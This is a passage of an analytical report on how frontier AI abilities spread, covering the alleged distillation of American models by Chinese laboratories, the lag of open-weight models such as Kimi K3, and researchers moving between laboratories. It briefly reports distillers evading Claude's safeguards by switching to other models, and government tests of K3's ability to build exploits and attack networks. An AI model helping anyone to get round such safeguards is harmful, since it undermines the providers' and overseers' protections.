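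Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in February that the followers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that observers had wrongly taken those advances as a sign that export controls were failing. In September it added that, in its own research, distillation had significantly improved coding, reasoning and agents' work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It gave no figures for those gains, so outsiders cannot tell how much distillation would have helped a strong laboratory, as opposed to a beginner.

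Calculations by Epoch AI suggest that a modest amount of text can do much to train a model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's abilities to smaller models. By Lambert's own assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is not far short. Size alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss them. A better reason is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and so had less to learn than a beginner.

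The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and their scores on three tests show how the result depends on the size of the student model. The second column counts active parameters, the ones a model uses for any single token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME, % | MATH, % | GPQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
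| Qwen 32B after distillation | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B after distillation | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B after distillation | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B after distillation | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, the easier of the two mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of its teacher's score. On AIME and on graduate-level science it kept about 70 per cent, so MATH alone understates how much performance is lost in distillation. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced pre-training compute several-fold when measured on the science test and more than a hundredfold when measured on MATH, but distrusted both figures because they were so far apart.

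Epoch AI therefore looked for cases that covered more abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they learned from, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory come close to the leaders' general level with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly the gap that Chinese companies face.

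### What a follower must still do itself

Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind R1. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which contain the mistakes it tends to make. Claude's answers contain Claude's mistakes, so comparing its good and bad attempts would mostly teach a follower to avoid errors it was not making. Lambert points out that generating the attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a follower needs its own chips for this part. It also needs software to run the process on a large scale and a supply of tasks that a computer can check.

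A stronger model can do some of the supporting work in training a weaker one. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) used it to write and test practice tasks. This saves people's time and some compute, but the weaker model still has to attempt the tasks itself.

A follower therefore copies a level of skill at the kinds of task it asked about, but not the means of reaching the next level. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax depended on the leader's release dates, because it could not collect answers from a model until that model was on sale. According to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The same researchers used distillation themselves in November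 2024, when they took about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on the resulting 10,750 examples.

That project used 5,000 answers, which a university can afford, to further train a Qwen model that a university could not have built itself. Distillation spreads existing abilities to many more people than could build a frontier model, and they can keep using those abilities even if the original seller cuts them off. But it threatens a closed class of experts less than it seems to, because somebody must still reach each new level of ability without distilling it from another model.

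A student model may occasionally outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once better than Opus, the larger model it had partly learned from. He thinks good data and quick iteration made the difference. Anthropic did this with its own staff and full access to both models, and no outside distiller has that access. Still, Epoch AI observes that a follower that catches up cheaply is better placed to get ahead with an idea of its own, and DeepSeek has had such ideas, including GRPO.

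### Washington's response

American companies acted before the government did. In early April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they and Microsoft set up in 2023 to work on safety. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill against the theft of American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Fudan University, which is critical of the policy, gives a detailed account of it. Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He called for the government and companies to share information and coordinate their defences, and for officials to explore ways of holding the foreign organisations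 accountable. He also accepted that legitimate distillation is essential to the field. The State Department later told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

In July American officials complained to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft.

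The strongest official claim came in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". This goes further than Anthropic did in February, but an error in the advisory makes it less convincing. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have combined separate periods by mistake, but the error bears directly on the claim they were trying to prove.

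They recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Just Security argued that these defences alone leave distillers with much to gain and almost nothing to lose. It proposed putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and imposing financial sanctions if they did not stop. It acknowledged that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had put no company on the list over distillation by mid-October. Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, one of which also covered models distilled from Chinese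 ones.

Putting a company on the Entity List may not achieve much on its own. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it over 17 days in June and July 2026. Courts have not yet decided whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. The most recent measure, which took effect on 19 November, is a licensing requirement for chips, meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

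### Selling a model while guarding it

In February Lambert thought that stopping distillation while selling answers through an API was almost impossible, and that restricting chips was far easier. A company could offer its best models only inside its own products, but he expected no leading laboratory to give up its API soon. Anthropic has since tried to keep selling answers while blocking access to the reasoning behind them. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that stops customers from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's encrypted reasoning. The rule first covered only new accounts, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every API customer.

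Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. That is much better than Lambert had expected, though only Anthropic has measured it. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic for these measures, now charges for some requests that it blocks, and does not know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic still sells Claude's final answers, and rivals can train models on them.

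A distiller can also move to another seller. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The companies could prevent this if they all adopted equally strict defences, but each would then have to turn away paying customers, including some honest ones, and any seller with looser rules would gain their business.

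The newsletter Interconnected, whose writer had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, predicted that an end to distillation would set them back only temporarily. It argued that independent laboratories distil because China lacks companies like those that pay experts to write training data for American developers, and that such an industry would not be hard to build. Laboratories inside large technology companies would need distillation less, it argued, because they have data from their own users. Anthropic later alleged that Alibaba, a large technology company, ran the largest distillation campaign of all. That counts against the claim that such laboratories need distillation less, but not against the prediction that the setback would be temporary.

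Reports from late November give some evidence of how large the setback is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Z.AI had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said new limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says it performs as well as models three or four times that size.

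## Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the model itself, not just the samples of its work that a rival gets through distillation. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude, published the weights of Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model up to that time. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American companies and officials had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

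If open models were as good as the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, AI experts would have little left to protect. By most measurements, open models are several months behind, but a lag in months doesn't reliably indicate how much weaker they are.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and put its weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. Along with the weights, it published a technical report and three of its infrastructure tools for training (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In nearly every layer, most of the parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any one token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. K3 works with text and images and can take in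 about a million tokens at once.

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the weights, code and documentation free of charge, but does not mention the training data. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both requirements.

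### K3 and the closed models of that month

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a week before K3, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 five weeks before K3. Moonshot compared K3 with both, taking some of their scores from public leaderboards. The last column of this selection shows GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model that had been one of the strongest open-weight models until K3's release.

| Test | What it measures | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
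|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics, % | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering, % | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming tasks, % | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Questions about large sets of documents, % | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 41.4 |

K3 was far ahead of GLM-5.2 in programming and close to the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on most tests, though Moonshot itself wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed both. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) counted the 35 tests that Moonshot published at launch and found K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

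Moonshot chose those 35 tests. According to scaling01, 24 of them concern vision or work as an agent, none concerns cybersecurity, and none is a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results from Epoch AI placed K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot notes that Fable 5 hit a fallback on 35 per cent of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered its score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to well-known tests at some expense to its general ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, but the results on tests that Moonshot did not choose are consistent with this suspicion.

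The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, examined K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

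The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers cannot use these versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 is so far behind in this field.

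### Measuring a lag

Most estimates of a lag look backwards from an open model's release. The pseudonymous programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the lag as

lag = D − T

The lag is D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of science, programming and work as an agent. GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

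But by mid-June GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, about a week earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore nine points behind the leader on its first day, which the formula doesn't reflect. If Fable 5 had scored 70, the gap would have been 19 points, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months. So a model can have a short lag and still be much weaker than the leader if the leader has just made a large advance.

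A buyer or a government may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Nobody can measure that in advance, but scaling01 extrapolated from past releases. scaling01 put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, using a preliminary, unofficial score for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and allows for their difficulty. On the same index, Moonshot and Z.AI would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from April, in late December, more than eight months after its release. The extrapolation uses only a handful of models from each company, and the range for Z.AI runs from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

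Epoch AI measures both the lag in time and the gap in score. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last day on which the leading model was not significantly better. To do this, it recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The measured lag is shorter than that partly because the 5 per cent rule favours open models. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

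### Three months to eight

The published estimates differ in what they compare.

| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and best model, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model and best model, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
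| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Leading open-weight models, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

These figures do not show open models closing in steadily on the leaders. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. AISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity in 2026 than in 2025, but the October figure comes from a different index and does not show whether the lag has grown since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. K3's unofficial score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, as thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*.

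The estimated lag depends more on the choice of test than on the small changes over time. By yaroslavvb's measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag on record, at 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train more aggressively towards the public ones. If so, the shortest estimates are the least reliable, and six to eight months is a better guess for abilities that developers have not trained towards.

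The figures for Chinese and open-weight models also cover different companies. Until 2025 the open-weight group included strong American models from Meta, which is probably one reason its average lag was only three months, compared with seven for Chinese models.

### The "no moat" memo

A leaked memo popularized the idea that open models would soon make secrecy pointless. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the memo, written by a Google employee, in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that keeps competitors away. Two months earlier, someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and volunteers quickly learned to adapt it on cheap hardware. The employee wrote that they were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and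 540 billion. He thought people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that very large models were slowing Google down.

He was right that adapting a model would become cheap and that no company would get years ahead of the best open models. The longest lag in yaroslavvb's record is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. But the quality gap that he saw closing "astonishingly quickly" still exists three years later.

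The progress also came from companies rather than from the volunteers he expected to make it. Even the volunteers of 2023 were improving a base model that Meta had paid to train. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, 23 were better than every earlier open model, and the recent ones among those 23 came from a few Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax. The strongest open model of July 2026 was also the largest, at more than 200 times the size of the models in the memo. People also kept paying for closed models. Anthropic alleges that three of those four Chinese companies opened fraudulent accounts to get answers from a closed model.

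### What a download transfers

Someone who downloads K3 has a working system Moonshot cannot take back. They can run it without sending their data to anyone, and train it further on their own material, such as a hospital's records or a company's code. They can also remove its safeguards. Clark stresses that most AI policy relies on a few companies controlling access to their models, and that companies lose this control once they release the weights.

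A downloadable model therefore weakens the threat Carvalho feared, that an AI sector could cut off a country that depends on it. After 27 July 2026, nobody could cut a country off from K3 if it had a copy and the machines to run it. A company could still withhold a better model, but its power would depend on how much better that model was. An office that wants help with documents would lose little, but for an army or a security service, a model that reaches step 17 of an attack is a poor replacement for one that reaches step 28.

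K3's weights do not contain the know-how that produced them. An engineer can see from the files how many layers K3 has and how they connect, and can learn more from Moonshot's report and tools. But the data recipe, the knowledge of which experiments failed and the skill of running the training stay with Moonshot's staff. Someone who wants a better model than K3 can wait for Moonshot to release one or train K3 further, though further training adds skills more easily than it raises general ability.

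Open weights are still some help to people who want to learn. Researchers can test new training methods on a strong model that they could never have afforded to build. This lets more people do useful research on AI, but it doesn't do much to increase the number who can build a frontier model.

### The machines to run it

K3 is also too large for an ordinary computer. Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion weights in about half a byte each, which comes to at least 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected. The model can answer at a useful speed only if the weights are in the chips' own fast memory. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 49 of them just to hold the model. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, has a little under 300 gigabytes, so six could hold the weights but would have little room for anything else.

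Northflank, a company that sells cloud hosting, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving K3 to users and has not published a minimum. If a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour, renting 64 of them for a year costs about $2.2 million. A large company, a ministry or a well-funded university can pay that, but a school or a small firm cannot.

Most people would therefore use K3 on someone else's machines, though anyone with a data centre can use it for free. The licence gives Moonshot some control over the companies that host it for others. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it and would need Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot's licence for K2, a year earlier, only required very large products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026).

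People can run weaker models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The lag is thus a few months for an organisation with a cluster and up to a year for a person with a good home computer, though the tests may overstate the small models' ability.

### Meta's changes of course

All of this depends on companies that spend heavily on a model and then give it away. For a time, Meta was the most important of them. In July 2023, after the LLaMA leak, it let anyone download Llama 2. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model only ten weeks older. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued at the time that releasing weights did not undercut the company's revenue, because it did not make its money by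 selling access to models.

Meta then fell behind. Its best open model of April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, scored slightly below the seven-month-old o1-preview. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Its next leading model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Epoch AI's table lists it as available only through an API. In August 2026, Meta again released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

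One company's decision whether to publish a model's weights can change the lag, without any new discovery. On 20 April 2026 the best closed model on Epoch AI's index scored about 158 and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored about 152. Meta's closed model, Muse Spark, scored 155. If Meta had published its weights, the gap between open and closed models would have been less than three points instead of six.

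The Chinese companies could change course too. Alibaba has released many open models but sells some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Moonshot reportedly told investors after K3's success that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong. Shareholders may ask why it gives away its most valuable product, and the new licence already reserves part of the income from it for Moonshot. Releasing weights wins companies that trail the leaders users and attention that they could not get by selling a second-best model. This benefit shrinks as they catch up, so the supply of open models may be least secure when these companies are closest to the frontier.

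### Models for selected users

The lag figures count from a closed model's public release. Some laboratories use their best models long before that, or never offer them to the public in full. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, though possibly an earlier version, from 24 February 2026, and selected organisations had access from 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Its score on Epoch AI's index is within about a point of scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. An open model that matches Fable 5 is therefore about three and a half months further behind Anthropic's staff than its measured lag suggests. How much a laboratory could do with those extra months depends on how much AI speeds up its own research.

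OpenAI has similarly split access to a single model. On 1 September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full functions to a small group of testers, with plans to widen access.

Both companies give safety as the reason, and the evidence supports them. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. But restricted release also gives a company the control over access that Burnham considered the mark of a ruling class. The company's managers decide who gets access, and they need not decide by expertise, so a security team at a bank may have a model that a leading AI researcher at a university cannot use.

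Their control lasts only until an open model reaches the same level, which in cybersecurity has recently taken four to seven months. AISI concluded that defenders have a short time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. In an example Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026, its researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the code of Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla publishes before users receive the update. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

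## Researchers who move between laboratories

The files that Moonshot released with Kimi K3 did not contain the staff's experience of building the model. That kind of knowledge leaves a laboratory mainly when people do. In California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters, a researcher can resign from one company and start at a competitor the following week, so no employer can keep a method to itself for long. This movement seems to be the most direct threat to a closed class of AI experts, though most researchers who leave go to a few similar companies, and it is less clear that anyone else learns much from their moves.

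### Meta, Thinking Machines and DeepMind

After Llama 4's weak results in April 2025 left Meta behind its rivals, Mark Zuckerberg tried that summer to hire people with the experience his company lacked. He put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new "superintelligence" group, and Meta recruited researchers for it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its pay offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). One researcher, who had co-founded a company that trained AI agents to use computers, reportedly received an offer of $250 million over four years. Meta also hired Daniel Gross away from Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

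Muse Spark, Meta's closed model of April 2026, was three points behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, or about three months at OpenAI's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Meta had cut its lag from at least seven months to about three within a year. The new staff were not the only cause, because Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of the recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

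Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had gathered a team of about 60, including 20 from OpenAI, before she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That July the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 three more members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Reports of two further departures followed a day later.

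Kahn and Goldman think the departures had several causes. New companies can offer shares that may become very valuable, but those shares are riskier, and the companies cannot match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay. They may also struggle to get enough chips, since Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers. Thinking Machines had released only one product by then, a service that helps developers adapt open models. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people there thought money was the main reason. Lilian Weng resigned in mid-2026, giving her health as a reason, and became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She reportedly rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

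Google DeepMind lost several senior researchers that summer. In June Noam Shazeer, who jointly led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Current and former employees quoted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the departures to cash offers from rivals, poor morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the prospect of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Some older staff had also joined to work at a research institute and ended up making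 products.

### How many people move

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common such moves are. Zeki Data, a British data company, has tried to count them using public information that it compiled in August 2026. It follows 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. They are research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that several laboratories use for almost everyone technical. The count leaves out managers, executives, interns and people who deal with customers.

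Zeki measures a laboratory's health by how many people join for each one who leaves. At DeepMind the figure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26.

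An older survey gives a different picture of DeepMind. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire published figures on how many of the people hired in the previous two years each company had kept, and DeepMind was close behind Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The table compares the two sources. Zeki's growth figures cover research and engineering staff only.

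| Company | Recent hires still there, 2025, % (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Growth in headcount per year, % (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 | 22 (2025) | 152 |
| Google DeepMind | 78 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27 |
| OpenAI | 67 | 5.7 (2025) | 97 |
| Meta | 64 | 3 (2025) | Not published |

The arrivals ratio depends on hiring as much as on leaving. A laboratory of 1,000 people that loses 100 in a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 200, though its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases. DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 could therefore come from slower hiring, more resignations or both. The figures also cover different periods, with DeepMind's covering one quarter of 2026 and the others covering all of 2025.

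The growth figures make it possible to estimate how many people actually leave. Let R be the arrivals per departure and g the year's growth as a share of the staff at the start. Growth is arrivals minus departures, so

share of staff leaving = g ÷ (R − 1)

For Anthropic this gives 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7 departures for every 100 people at the start of the year. For OpenAI it gives 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21 per 100. These are rough estimates, because they assume that each company grew in 2025 at its average rate. Like SignalFire's findings, they indicate that Anthropic keeps its people better than OpenAI does, but the difference is about threefold, while the arrivals ratios suggest a fourfold difference.

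Zeki also reports that DeepMind has had a net loss of expertise in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2 per cent of the past year's leavers and 15.6 per cent of the joiners. But DeepMind hires about two people for every one who leaves, so per 100 leavers it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their share of its staff may be falling while their number rises.

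The bigger limitation is that Zeki's figures give every person the same weight, so Shazeer's departure counts no more than a junior engineer's. The figures exclude executives, probably including Dean. They also miss people without a public profile, which Nolan notes may make the total too low.

### What goes with a researcher

A researcher's memory of failed experiments can save a new employer time and money, even if it includes no finished method. Suppose a team has ten ideas, one of which will work, and testing each takes two weeks and costs $1 million. If the team tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the one that works. If a new colleague has seen six of the others fail elsewhere, the team has only four left to test and will need 2.5 tests on average, which saves an average of $3 million and six weeks.

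In practice, the saving from knowing what failed elsewhere is smaller and less certain, because an idea that failed on one company's models may work on another's. The knowledge is still useful because papers seldom report failures, though DeepSeek's paper on R1 did. A rival could learn of OpenAI's failures with o1 only from someone who had worked there.

Researchers can also pass on particular facts easily. Anyone on the R1 project could have remembered how loosely DeepSeek set the limit on each update and shared the value in a single conversation. Facts like this go out of date quickly because the next model may need a different setting, while judgement about how to search for the setting stays useful for longer.

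When a researcher leaves, the employer keeps the source code, the training data, the records of past experiments and the chips. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI claimed as secrets the code of its Grok model, its training methods, the design of its computing clusters, the cabling, power supply and cooling of its data centres, and the prices it pays suppliers. Nobody can carry much of that in their head. A researcher who joins another frontier laboratory can do without it, because the new employer has its own code, data and clusters. A researcher who moves to a university or a small firm would have to build these things first or work on something that doesn't need them.

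Much know-how also belongs to a team rather than to any one member, as the division of work on R1 showed. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that technology companies therefore overpay for individual stars. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger collaborations consistently had more impact, even after adjusting for self-citation.

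Companies seem to have found a partial answer in hiring several people who already work together. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper, three of Murati's founding team went back to OpenAI on the same day, and Dean left with three colleagues. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind people were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". The members of such a group share habits and know who is good at what.

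Teams can also break up without anyone resigning. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of them to other projects over the previous year. Some went to Gemini and others to work on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion. Thirteen of the 29 have left DeepMind. Frequent departures also harm the employers people leave, because they interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. A laboratory that loses half a team may lose know-how even if its competitor gains little.

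### What the law protects

Employers have two main legal tools to stop know-how from leaving. They can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. They can also sue people who take trade secrets.

Most American states enforce non-compete agreements if the time and area they cover are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, including non-competes, with a few exceptions. Since 2024, courts have had to read the section broadly and apply it to non-competes in employment contracts, however narrowly they are worded. A companion section, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*, extends the rule to agreements signed outside California.

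Trade-secret law still applies in California, but it protects less than companies would like. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that it had a secret and took reasonable steps to guard it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Source code and unpublished training methods can qualify, but not a researcher's general skill or anything that people in the field already know or could readily find out.

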